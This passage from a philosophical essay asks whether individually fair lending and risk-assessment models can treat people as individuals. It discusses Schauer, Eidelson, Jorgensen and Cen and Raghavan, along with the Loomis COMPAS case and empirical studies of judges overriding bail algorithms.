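Binns argues that individual fairness doesn't deliver individualised justice because models judge people by what others did. It also falls short for a separate reason, which applies even when nobody generalises from earlier cases. The condition is comparative, requiring only that similar people be treated similarly. A panel of loan officers with no data on past borrowers could refuse every application unread and satisfy individual fairness without assessing anybody. Somebody who accepts statistical generalisation can still object to that.

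Adding Eva's inverse condition helps only a little. The gap in treatment must then equal the distance between the people, which usually rules out refusing everyone. But if Ana and Cara are the only applicants and are 0.1 apart, the lender can give them chances of 0.60 and 0.70, or 0.10 and 0.20. The stronger condition fixes the gap between their chances but not the chances themselves, and the lender can satisfy it without considering why Ana missed her payments.

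## Does treating someone as an individual rule out generalisation?

Suppose the lender hires a loan officer who does consider why Ana missed her payments. The officer reads her letter from the hospital and decides that she is a good risk. This looks like individualised justice because the officer has assessed Ana's own case, but Schauer would say that the officer is still generalising, only less obviously than a model does.

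### Schauer's challenge

Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) defends decisions that rely on sound generalisations. Many people think it is wrong to judge somebody by a generalisation that has exceptions, even if the statistics behind it are good. Schauer writes that this belief "may not even be plausible" (quoted in Beeghly 2018, *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*).

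His main reason is that evidence about an individual also depends on generalisations. If an eyewitness says that a blue bus hit a pedestrian, a court has reason to believe this only because witnesses who see something up close and in good light usually report it correctly. If such witnesses are right 80% of the time, the court's confidence comes from the record of other sightings, much as it would come from a statistic if it learned that one company runs 80% of the buses on that road. Similarly, a doctor can draw a conclusion from a patient's positive test only because of how often the test was positive in earlier patients with and without the disease.

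Applied to Ana, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The lender can't observe whether Ana will repay, so it has to rely on evidence.
2. A fact about Ana is evidence only if facts of that kind tend to go with repayment or with default.
3. The lender can learn what tends to go with what only from other cases.
4. So any judgement about whether Ana will repay generalises from other cases.

The officer also has to generalise to treat the letter as a reason to grant the loan. They have to believe that letters on hospital paper are usually genuine, that people in hospital often can't deal with their bills, and that people who miss payments for this reason usually pay once they are well.

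The "other cases" can come from the same person's past. An officer who has known Ana for twenty years could rely on Ana's own record, but would still have to assume that she will keep behaving as she has.

*Differences That Make a Difference* makes a similar claim about profiling, calling it "a universal feature of human cognition and practice". It also illustrates the opposing complaint with a well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children and asks a prospective employer not to judge her by her group. If Schauer is right, the employer can't grant her request simply by refusing to generalise, because inferring ambition from her CV is also generalising.

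### Are all generalisations alike?

One can accept Schauer's argument and still think some generalisations are worse than others. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, take this position on criminal trials. They agree that no evidence points uniquely to one person, since even a DNA match relies on traits that several people could share. But they think evidence can be specific to a case.

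Suppose people with a burglary conviction commit 80% of the burglaries in an area but make up only 1% of its population. A suspect then seems about 80 times as likely to have such a conviction if guilty as if innocent, so by Bayes' theorem learning that they have one should multiply the odds of guilt by 80. Di Bello and colleagues also discuss a real case, *United States v. Vue* (1994), in which someone sent a package of drugs to the address of two Hmong brothers in Minneapolis. Police data showed that 95% of the city's smuggling cases involved Hmong people, who were 6% of the population. By the same reasoning, if the package alone made guilt 50% likely, the brothers' ethnicity would raise this to more than 90%.

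Di Bello and colleagues think this reasoning confuses two hypotheses. The profile makes it more likely that the suspect has committed some burglary, but the trial is about one particular burglary. The 80% is an average over many kinds of burglary, and prior offenders may commit a far smaller share of the kind on trial. Since nobody knows the figure for that kind, they conclude that the profile isn't evidence of guilt in this case. They compare the profile to an eyewitness report when nobody knows how far away the witness was or how good the light was.

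This seems to prove less than they want. In one of their illustrations, only 40% of the burglars who strike wealthy areas by day have earlier convictions. If 1% of the population has one, a conviction still multiplies the odds by 40. A conviction would be irrelevant only if the share fell to 1%. Uncertainty about the exact share makes the profile harder to weigh, but not worthless.

The distinction between case-specific evidence and profiling is still useful. Suppose a witness saw a young man at the scene of a burglary, and the defendant is a young man. This is case-specific evidence because it concerns a particular time and place and has a presumed causal link to the crime. If the prosecution instead argues that young men commit more burglaries than older men, it uses the same trait as a profile. Most people object only to the second argument, although the trait is equally poor at distinguishing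 the defendant from other young men in both.

The letter is specific evidence about why Ana missed two payments. If the lender instead assumed that she was careless because most people who miss payments are careless, it would be profiling her. But the lender mainly wants to predict whether she will repay. Di Bello and colleagues think profiling is less troubling in bail decisions, where a judge estimates the risk of any future offence and doesn't assign blame for a particular one. A loan decision is closer to a bail decision than to a trial, so their argument gives Ana grounds to complain if the lender calls her careless, but much weaker grounds if it gives her a 0.60 chance of repaying.

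Other replies to Schauer look for a different dividing line. One is that good evidence should track the truth. If Ana hadn't been in hospital, there would probably be no letter, whereas her two missed payments would be on file whether or not she was careless. Another is that if good evidence turns out to be misleading, there should be something to explain. If Ana was never in hospital, we would want to know where the letter came from. But if she repays despite her missed payments, that needs no explanation, because 60 out of 100 people with her record also repaid. A third is that good evidence should rule out the relevant alternatives, such as a bank error. Di Bello and colleagues argue that all three implicitly depend on the evidence being specific to the case.

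Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, suggests that the test is how easily new evidence could change the conclusion. She thinks it is negligent or reckless to harm somebody intentionally based on a belief that further information could easily overturn. Suppose the lender refuses anybody with less than a 0.70 chance of repaying. Ana's 0.60 is too low, but one letter would raise it to 0.90, so the lender's belief is fragile. It would be sturdier if the lender had already asked the obvious questions. Jorgensen adds that more harmful actions require sturdier beliefs, so a lender can presumably act on weaker grounds than a sentencing judge.

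### What is left of the strict ideal?

Binns's strict ideal allows no inference from earlier cases. These replies to Schauer only distinguish better generalisations from worse ones, so none of them successfully defends that ideal.

No trained model can satisfy the strict ideal, whatever its features or metric, because training fits the model to past outcomes. In this sense Binns is right that individually fair models can't deliver individualised justice. But a loan officer who predicts whether Ana will repay also fails to satisfy it. This weakens Binns's closing suggestion that people who want individual treatment should perhaps reconsider using machine learning. If the objection is only to inference from earlier cases, they would have to reconsider using loan officers too. Binns could reply with his other point, that individual assessment may call for new kinds of information and reasoning,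 which an officer may well handle better than a fixed form.

The strict ideal makes more sense for questions that aren't predictions, such as whether it is fair to hold the missed payments against Ana. The officer needs general knowledge to believe her letter, but can judge whether illness is a good excuse without knowing how often ill people repay. However, most lenders want to know whether they will be repaid, and a good excuse isn't enough to determine that.

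So anyone who wants individual treatment in lending needs a weaker account of it.

### Using the information the lender can get

On one simple account, we treat people as individuals when we don't judge them by their group membership. Beeghly tests this with the example of a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket. The child sees somebody in a uniform and assumes that this person works there and will help her. She has judged a stranger by group membership, but it's hard to believe that she has wronged anybody. Beeghly calls this "the problem of absurdity".

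The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen avoids the problem. Under his 2011 definition, which Beeghly quotes, one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment is informed by "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". The child meets this definition because the uniform is the only information she has.

The lender that records only income and missed payments fails to treat Ana as an individual. Her letter is relevant, since it raises her estimated chance of repaying from 0.60 to 0.90, and easy to get, since she is offering it. The form's lack of space for letters doesn't excuse the lender, because the lender wrote the form. But if checking her history cost more than the loan would earn, the information wouldn't be reasonably available, and the lender could rely on the record.

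A learned model can satisfy this account. It needs features for whatever is relevant and practical to collect, including hospital stays, and a metric that takes those features into account, such as the earlier one under which Ana and Ben are 0.375 apart.

Ana won't necessarily get a better result under this account. If the letter says that her illness will probably return, the lender has to consider that too. Jorgensen reports Lippert-Rasmussen's own observation that more personal treatment can be worse.

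A more serious difficulty is that the definition has no exception for information that people think a lender shouldn't use. In the Finnish credit case, gender helped to predict payment defaults. Unless the man's gender added nothing to what the company could predict from his income and debts, this account seems to require the company to consider his gender, which the tribunal had forbidden. One could define "relevant" to exclude gender, but that exclusion would rest on some other moral principle.

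Beeghly raises two further objections. The first is that what counts as reasonably available depends on the practical consequences of getting it. In 1965, employees at Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, refused to serve anybody who looked queer. An employee could have talked to a teenager before deciding he was a troublemaker, but he might have lost his job for doing so. The worse the consequences for the employee, the easier it is to say that he treated the teenager as an individual. For the second objection, Beeghly imagines a man raised in a closed sect who passes a protest outside Dewey's on a bus and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He has no way to learn better, so he may satisfy the definition, but he still wrongs them.

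The other objection is that the definition doesn't explain why it matters if we fail to treat someone as an individual. If Fatima judges a cup without using all the information she could get, then by this definition she fails to treat the cup as an individual, but she hasn't wronged it. So we need a further reason why people are entitled to this treatment and cups aren't. I think the objection is right, though a lender could still use the definition as a practical standard once somebody had supplied that reason.

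### Respecting Ana's choices

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, offers such a reason. On his view, people are individuals in a morally important sense because they are autonomous. They can reflect on their desires and partly shape their lives through their own choices. Physical separateness isn't enough, because rocks have that too. Conjoined twins aren't fully separate, but each has her own will and we owe each of them individual treatment.

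Two conditions follow, which Beeghly quotes from his 2016 book. The character condition requires a decision-maker to give "reasonable weight" to evidence of how a person has exercised their autonomy in shaping their life, when that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. The agency condition forbids making judgements about a person's choices in a way that disparages their capacity to choose.

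In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson compares ignoring a person's choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. He gives the example of rejecting someone's application for a job or for admission to the bar because of an old criminal record, despite obvious evidence that they have changed. The record may be accurate and may predict something, but the decision ignores what the applicant has since made of their life.

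Neither condition forbids using statistics. Eidelson even thinks respect can require a decision-maker to consider race, because race affects the options people have had and therefore what can be inferred about them from their choices. He thinks an inference from race conflicts with respect for individuality only when it displaces other relevant information about a person's choices.

This account explains better than Lippert-Rasmussen's why the hospital stay matters. Ana didn't choose to be ill, so her missed payments are little evidence of the kind of borrower she has made herself. Ben neglected his payments, so missing them is stronger evidence about him. If Ana rang the lender from hospital and cleared the arrears the week she got home, the lender would also have to give that some weight to meet the character condition.

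An individually fair model could do this if its features separated what people chose from what happened to them. The feature "missed two payments while in hospital, then cleared the arrears within a week" makes that distinction, but "missed two payments" doesn't. The model's metric would also have to put Ana and Ben some distance apart because of this distinction.

The agency condition is harder to apply. A score of 0.60 means Ana could either repay or default, and Beeghly points out that a statistical claim is only about what is likely. The decision tree in the earlier example gave Ana a 0% chance of repaying because two borrowers had defaulted. If the lender took this to mean that she couldn't repay, whatever she decided, the lender would violate the condition. But the same number could just be a bad estimate from very little data, so whether the lender disparages Ana's agency depends on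 how it interprets the number.

Beeghly argues that these conditions also miss some wrongful stereotyping. The man on the bus may have no access to evidence about how the protesters have lived. He may also think that they freely chose to act as they did, in which case he criticises their choices without denying their capacity to choose. A lender with the same contempt for applicants from some town might therefore also meet the conditions, if it had no reasonable way to find out about them.

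The account also gives little direct help to people whose circumstances matter more than their choices. Suppose a blood test proves that Ana's illness will never return. The result is relevant to whether she will repay, but it isn't evidence of how she has used her autonomy. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition requires the lender to consider the result, while the character condition doesn't.

Beeghly concludes that the complaint "you didn't treat me as an individual" always depends on some other moral objection, and that it covers only some cases of wrongful stereotyping. She doesn't propose a rival definition. On Beeghly's view, Ana should be able to say what is bad about the lender ignoring her letter. She might say that it penalises her for being ill, or that it shows contempt for her efforts to clear the debt. Either would be a reason to read the letter, but they might call for different features.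 Clearing the arrears matters a great deal to the complaint about contempt, but less to the one about illness.

### Risks that Ana could reasonably reject

Castro (2019), in *What's Wrong with Machine Bias*, starts from a puzzle about the software that courts use in bail, parole and sentencing decisions. These tools reproduce past discrimination, but the evidence may still support their judgements, so it is hard to say what is wrong with them without also condemning statistical inferences that seem acceptable.

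One possible answer is based on the risk of error. Every way of classifying people leads to some mistakes, so nobody can demand a policy without any. But a person might reasonably reject a policy that exposes them to a high risk of misclassification when a better one would burden others very little. On this account, the lender treats Ana as an individual if it doesn't impose such a risk on her.

The earlier figures allow a rough test. Of 100 borrowers with Ana's record, 60 repaid, including 18 of the 20 who had been in hospital. Suppose 100 similar people now apply and the lender refuses everybody below 0.70:

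| Policy | Approved | Approved but would default | Refused but would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask about hospital stays | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Ask about hospital stays | 20 | 2 | 42 |

If the lender doesn't ask, it wrongly refuses 18 of the 20 people in Ana's position. Asking takes a minute or two and lets the lender make some good loans, so it would have difficulty giving Ana a good reason for not asking. Ben loses nothing if the lender asks, because it refuses him under both policies. But 42 people without a hospital stay would also have repaid, and some of them might reasonably ask for a further question that would help them.

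A learned model can satisfy this account if it uses the easily collected information that prevents the most serious errors. However, individual fairness can conflict with the account. Under the earlier metric, which puts Ana and Ben 0.375 apart, the lender can't approve everybody in Ana's position and refuse everybody in Ben's. If it instead approves applicants by lottery, using their estimated chances of repaying as the probabilities, it will refuse about two of the 18 hospital patients who would have repaid. They might well object, though the lottery would also give loans to many applicants like Ben whom the cut-off excluded.

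The account's weak point is the word "reasonably". If hospital checks were expensive and raised everybody's interest rate, other borrowers would also have a complaint, and the account has no formula for weighing theirs against Ana's. The size of the risk also depends on which reference class the lender uses for Ana.

### Control, transparency and burdens

Jorgensen approaches the question through the criminal case of Charles Shonubi, who was convicted of smuggling heroin into the United States on eight trips. To estimate how much he had smuggled in total, the court multiplied the amount found on him by eight. After an appeal, the prosecution used statistics on the average amounts found on other smugglers at the same airport. The appeal court sent the case back again because these figures weren't about Shonubi specifically. He had already been found guilty, so the presumption of innocence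 can't explain the problem with using them.

More personal treatment doesn't explain the right to be treated as an individual either. A model with a large database can tailor a criminal sentence closely to somebody's features, but it still bases the sentence on what similar people did. Jorgensen concludes that this right is a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law. The law has to be justifiable to each person subject to it, and wrongdoing by some people doesn't justify imposing extra burdens on others who resemble them.

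She sets at least three conditions for using a predictor in criminal law:

- Control: the predictor must be "subject to agents' deliberate control".
- Transparency: people must be able to know that the authorities use it, clearly enough to criticise it or press for reform.
- Burdens: any unavoidable extra burden must be outweighed by benefits to the same people who bear it.

The control condition excludes age, race and gender, as well as circumstances people have little real chance of escaping, such as a poor education or life in a high-crime neighbourhood. Jorgensen is unsure that much predictive value would remain for street crime, but thinks the conditions leave more room for predicting financial fraud.

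A common worry is that transparency lets people game the system. Jorgensen replies that this is harmful only if people can easily change the predictor without changing what it is meant to measure. If Ben learns that missed payments count against him and starts paying on time, the lender loses nothing. If he learns that applicants who type in capital letters default more often, he can stop typing in capitals, but then capitals weren't a very good predictor to rely on.

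Jorgensen limits these conditions to criminal law, though she thinks the underlying interest may extend further. They don't fit lending well. It seems reasonable for a lender to ask about income, but many people can't do much to change theirs, and Jorgensen lists income among the measures of disadvantage that criminal courts shouldn't use. A lender that ignored income would give some people loans they couldn't afford. A version for lending would presumably need to relax the control condition, perhaps because refusing a loan can protect an applicant from debt they couldn't repay.

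A lender applying the condition should also recognise that Ana didn't control her missed payments. If it records avoidable missed payments, Ana has none and Ben has two, and Ben could have controlled that difference. A lender that applied the condition mechanically might instead decide that its metric should ignore Ana's hospital stay because she didn't control it, which would put Ana and Ben back at distance zero.

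With that feature, public rules and some allowance for income, an individually fair model could probably satisfy a version of Jorgensen's account. The inequality would contribute little to this, since it doesn't require the lender to disclose which features it uses. Svea Ekonomi's score would fail the account because it uses age, gender and first language, whatever metric the company chose.

### Is fairness in burdens enough?

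In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera (2025) argues that Jorgensen's account misses what matters most. Sabera starts from Eidelson's view that treating people as individuals means respecting them as people who make their own choices. In criminal law, Sabera takes this to mean punishing people only for what they have done. Even a perfectly fair distribution of predicted risk would then be wrong if it made some people's sentences longer.

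Sabera also doubts that the control condition protects autonomy. Defendants assessed with COMPAS answer questions about their associations and how often they feel discouraged. People may have less control over these things than it seems, since somebody from a poor, heavily policed area is more likely to have friends with arrest records. Sabera further objects that if courts use prediction for fraud but not for street crime, fraudsters could get harsher treatment than people who commit more serious offences.

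Jorgensen has a fairly good reply to part of this. Her conditions already depend on autonomy. She wants predictors to be controllable so that burdens follow from people's own responsible actions, and public so that people can plan around them. She also warns against using even controllable predictors when they concern private choices. Because she excludes things that people have "little real chance of escaping", she can also exclude friends' arrest records, which she lists among the measures of disadvantage that courts shouldn't use.

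On fraud, she can say that extra scrutiny is a smaller burden for well-off suspects and isn't a punishment. This reply is weaker for sentencing, because she acknowledges that prediction there could lead to longer sentences. If a judge adds a year because of a lawful choice the defendant made, the defendant could have avoided the extra year but still serves it for a crime that hasn't happened. Sabera's objection seems strongest here, and making the burdens fairer wouldn't resolve it.

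The dispute matters less for Ana, because refusing a loan isn't a punishment. A lender may consider what she will probably do, even if a sentencing judge shouldn't. But Sabera's starting point still applies, since the lender may or may not take Ana's choices seriously when it makes its prediction.

### Which accounts can a model satisfy?

The answer to whether an individually fair model can treat Ana as an individual depends on the account:

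| Account | What the lender must do | Can an individually fair learned model comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ideal | Infer nothing from earlier cases | No, with any features or metric |
| Lippert-Rasmussen | Use all relevant information it can reasonably get | Yes, if it records facts like the hospital stay and the metric lets them count |
| Eidelson | Give weight to Ana's past choices and respect her capacity to choose | Yes, if its features separate choices from bad luck and the lender doesn't treat scores as fate |
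| Reasonable rejection | Avoid risks of error that Ana could reasonably reject | Probably, if it asks cheap, useful questions and the metric doesn't force too many lotteries |
| Jorgensen, extended to loans | Use controllable, public predictors and justify unavoidable burdens | Perhaps, with avoidable missed payments as a feature and an exception for income |

Individual fairness alone isn't enough for any of the weaker accounts, since it still permits the lender to refuse everybody unread.

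The weaker accounts can also require different metrics. Suppose a man and a woman have the same finances, and gender still helps to predict whether they will repay. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, the lender should take gender into account, so its metric must put them some distance apart. Under Jorgensen's control condition, gender shouldn't affect the decision, and the natural metric puts them at distance zero. Recording more about each of them may shrink the disagreement, because income and debts may explain most of what gender predicted. If any disagreement remains, the lender has to decide which account to follow before it can choose a metric.

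## Can human review supply individualised justice?

Suppose the lender keeps its model but lets a loan officer change any decision. The officer can read Ana's letter from the hospital, ask her questions and consider things the application form has no place for.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, points out that people who want humans to check algorithmic decisions often use ideas from legal philosophy and tend to assume the ideal of individualised justice. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal.

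Binns's claim is about what individualised justice requires, so it could be true even if models predict better than people do. But Schauer's challenge applies to it, because an officer who predicts whether Ana will repay is generalising too. The claim is more plausible when the question is whether it's fair to hold the missed payments against her. A model could estimate how often officers have excused such payments, but somebody would still have to decide whether her excuse is good.

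Human judgement also isn't enough by itself. An officer who confirms every recommendation without opening the letters gives Ana nothing that the model didn't.

### Consistency, and who gets an officer

Binns distinguishes individualised justice from consistency and from non-discrimination. The first challenge he identifies is how to accommodate all three when people and algorithms share a decision.

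If Ana's officer accepts illness as an excuse and another officer rejects an identical letter, the second applicant can complain of inconsistency, even though both officers considered the case in front of them. The lender could restore consistency by announcing that illness excuses up to two missed payments, but this would replace the officers' judgement with another fixed criterion, which would fail the next applicant with an unusual story.

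Discretion can also let prejudice affect decisions. If officers find excuses more convincing from people who resemble them, each decision may look individualised while the decisions as a whole are discriminatory. No single applicant could detect this, so the lender would need statistics on groups.

Human decision-makers can be very inconsistent with one another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After hearing from both sides, a magistrate either releases the defendant on a personal bond or sets an amount of cash bail. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The 76% is probably too high, because the researchers had already removed decisions that didn't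 fit a magistrate's usual pattern. They also built models of each magistrate's decisions. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of two of the magistrates gave different results in 94% of cases.

Binns's second challenge is that people may not get an equal share of human judgement. Suppose the lender automatically approves scores of 0.70 or more, refuses scores below 0.50 and sends the rest to officers. Ana scores 0.60, so an officer reads her letter. An applicant who missed four payments during a longer illness might score 0.45, and nobody would read his letter, although he arguably needs individual consideration more than she does.

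The same thing can happen to groups. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two towns. In the first town, 40 applicants fall in the middle band, but in the second, where most scores are lower, only 10 do. If the officers approve half of the files they see, they approve 20 people from the first town and 5 from the second. This would happen even if the officers were perfectly fair, because the model's scores determine which files reach them.

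The lender could instead review any refusal on request. But this would favour applicants who have the time and confidence to ask. Reviewing every application would solve that problem, but it would bring back most of the work the model was supposed to save.

### The Loomis case

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the conflict between group data and individual treatment in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the other charges at sentencing.

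The report prepared for sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the risk tool discussed earlier. The scores appeared as three bars, on a scale from one to ten, for the risk of pretrial misconduct, any reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as high risk, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history on supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences totalled six years in prison and five under supervision.

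Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process in three ways. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its method secret, so he couldn't check the scores' accuracy. The tool took account of gender. He also argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence, based on the charges and his own character, whereas COMPAS relied on data about groups.

His description of the tool was well supported. His expert witness compared it to the way insurers sort drivers into risk groups, and Northpointe stated in its own guide that risk assessment was not about "prediction at the individual level". Wisconsin's corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision. That person would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

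The court agreed that individualised sentencing was a cornerstone of Wisconsin law, and that a sentence determined by COMPAS would raise due process problems. But it rejected Loomis's claim. In its view, a score that a judge weighs with other factors provides more complete information, which helps the judge to arrive at an individualised sentence. Judges could use scores to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, decide whether somebody could live safely under supervision, and set the conditions. The court also imposed limits:

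- A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- A score may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community.
- The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence.
- The report must carry written warnings, including that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals, and that some studies question how the tool classifies minority offenders.

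The court upheld Loomis's sentence. The sentencing judge had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the court concluded that the score had received little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned the score. So the case doesn't settle what should happen when a score changes a sentence. A judge's later statement is also weak evidence of what influenced the original decision.

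Two justices wrote separately to tighten the ruling. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that the lawyers had few answers when the court asked how COMPAS worked, and that her colleagues had nevertheless refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

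The legal scholar Paul Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, reads the decision as an attempt to let statistics inform moral judgement but not override it. He doubts the compromise will last, partly because people may defer too much to automated advice.

The ruling protects individualised sentencing by requiring the judge to have reasons other than the COMPAS score, but the court didn't ask how individual those reasons were. Loomis's history on supervision suggested a high risk largely because people who have failed before tend to fail again, which is also a generalisation. The seriousness of his crime, by contrast, mattered whether or not it predicted anything. The court noted that COMPAS was not designed to address some purposes of sentencing, such as retribution.

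On gender, the court reached nearly the opposite result from the Finnish tribunal. It accepted that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women, and held that including gender made the scores more accurate. However, Loomis hadn't brought a constitutional equal protection claim, which would have raised the question of discrimination more directly.

### Do overrides use relevant facts?

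The corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool didn't account for. Whether such overrides improve decisions is partly an empirical question.

Legal scholars have given reasons to doubt that human review can supply individualised justice. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions rely too much on what can be quantified, but add that humans often review algorithmic output badly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a trap in which policymakers respond to an algorithm's limitations by adding a human to the process.

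Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the evidence from criminal justice. They separate the recorded facts a tool uses from two things that affect only the judge. One is relevant information the tool lacks, such as an expression of remorse. The other is noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. A judge who overrides the tool can therefore make the prediction better or worse, depending on whether the override is based on relevant information or noise.

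The most detailed study of this is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023). They examined 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation. They overrode the recommendation in 18% of all cases, and in 54% of the cases where the algorithm recommended detention.

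A strict judge and a lenient one will both depart from the algorithm even if they rank defendants by risk as it does. To remove this effect, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They measured misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime.

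Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everybody below a given risk score, and the researchers used those judges' cases to estimate how everyone below that score would behave if released.

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

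To find out why, the researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the recorded facts. Any difference between a judge and the imitation must come from something outside those facts, either relevant information or noise. The better judges outperformed their imitation, which suggests they used relevant facts the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges did worse than theirs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar result from New York City, where Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that a model trained to predict judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

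In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges reported giving more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predicted little, and became harsher after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows their release rate falling by up to about 12 percentage points. These judges were treating defendants worse because of what a stranger had done, which individualised justice is meant to prevent.

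But this court was a poor test of individual attention. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. An officer who interviews Ana at length might do better, or might just pick up more noise.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favourable to human judgement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and release without payment. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases where the judge had not seen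 it and 24% of cases where the judge had. In most disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation.

Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have made them less accurate for failures to appear and new violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well. A large language model from 2024 also did worse than the judge, though models then were far weaker than those of 2026.

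The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases where the judge didn't see its advice, whereas the judge imposed it in only 25%. A harsher rule makes more mistakes of this kind even if it identifies risky defendants just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by fixing the release rate, but Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the decisions without adjusting for it, so their result doesn't show that the judge knew more about the defendants.

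The Texas study comes closer to identifying facts that a model lacks. Manchanda and colleagues looked for decisions that no accurate, simple model of the magistrate could reproduce. These made up about 18% of all decisions, ranging from 2% to 33% by magistrate. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these decisions. Every one involved an error on the form, a record from outside the county, or a case detail missing from the data.

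One of these cases closely resembles Ana's. A defendant had missed a court date, which normally counts against release, but explained that he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. The magistrate granted a personal bond. In another pair of cases, both defendants faced the same class of family assault charge, but the magistrates' notes described much worse violence in one. Only the defendant in the less violent case got a personal bond.

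So magistrates sometimes act on facts that the data leaves out. The 18% only roughly measures how often this happens, because it includes form errors, and because a magistrate may also have listened carefully in cases that a simple rule happens to predict. The study didn't examine what defendants did after release, so it doesn't show whether these details made the decisions more accurate.

### Accuracy and justice to the individual

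Even a perfect measure of accuracy would leave out part of what Ana wants. Suppose an officer interviews 20 applicants who missed payments while in hospital, approves them all, and two default. Those two count as errors, although the officer considered each case properly. A model might make fewer errors, but the people it wrongly refused could still complain that nobody had read their letters.

How much this matters depends on the decision. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so accuracy was a large part of doing the job well. A sentencing judge must also decide what the offender deserves, and records of later arrests cannot show whether that decision was right.

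However, accuracy still matters to individual treatment. A judge whose overrides are no better than random may be paying attention to the wrong things about the defendant. The better judges in the study were also more likely to set conditions such as drug treatment or counselling instead of cash bail. Knowing more about somebody can lead a judge to a different kind of decision, and comparing release and misconduct rates captures only part of that benefit.

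Overrides can also conflict with non-discrimination. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) of judges in Virginia who received risk assessments at sentencing. Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the algorithm's advice. Only race was associated with harsher treatment, with Black offenders receiving longer sentences. This is the kind of pattern Binns warns about in his first challenge, though it doesn't prove prejudice in any particular case.

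However, the review found little sign that judges defer too much to these tools, which was Daly's worry. In Virginia, the algorithm's influence declined over time.

### The right to be an exception

If human attention is scarce and unreliable, a lender needs a principle for deciding when to look beyond its model. Cen and Raghavan (2022) propose one in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. They argue that a decision-maker shouldn't presume that a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before applying the rule, the decision-maker should take due care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception, with greater care required when the risk of harm is higher.

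Their argument begins with how models learn. Training usually minimises average error, and accuracy is also an average, so a model can do well overall and still be wrong about Ana. The lender can't list the exceptions in advance, because if it knew who they were, it would correct the rule. The right therefore concerns how carefully the lender decides, and a person can invoke it without proving that the model made a mistake.

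Cen and Raghavan connect this right with dignity, meaning respect for each person's particularity. They cite *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court held that a death sentence requires considering the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence.

They name three factors that determine whether a rule respects the right, and Ana's application illustrates how these might work:

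- Harm: if Ana wants a small loan for a sofa, a quick look at her file may be enough. If a refusal would cost her her home, the lender should presume that she is an exception and refuse only when it is sufficiently confident that she isn't.
- Individualisation: a rule that takes account of her hospital stay fits her circumstances better than one that only counts missed payments.
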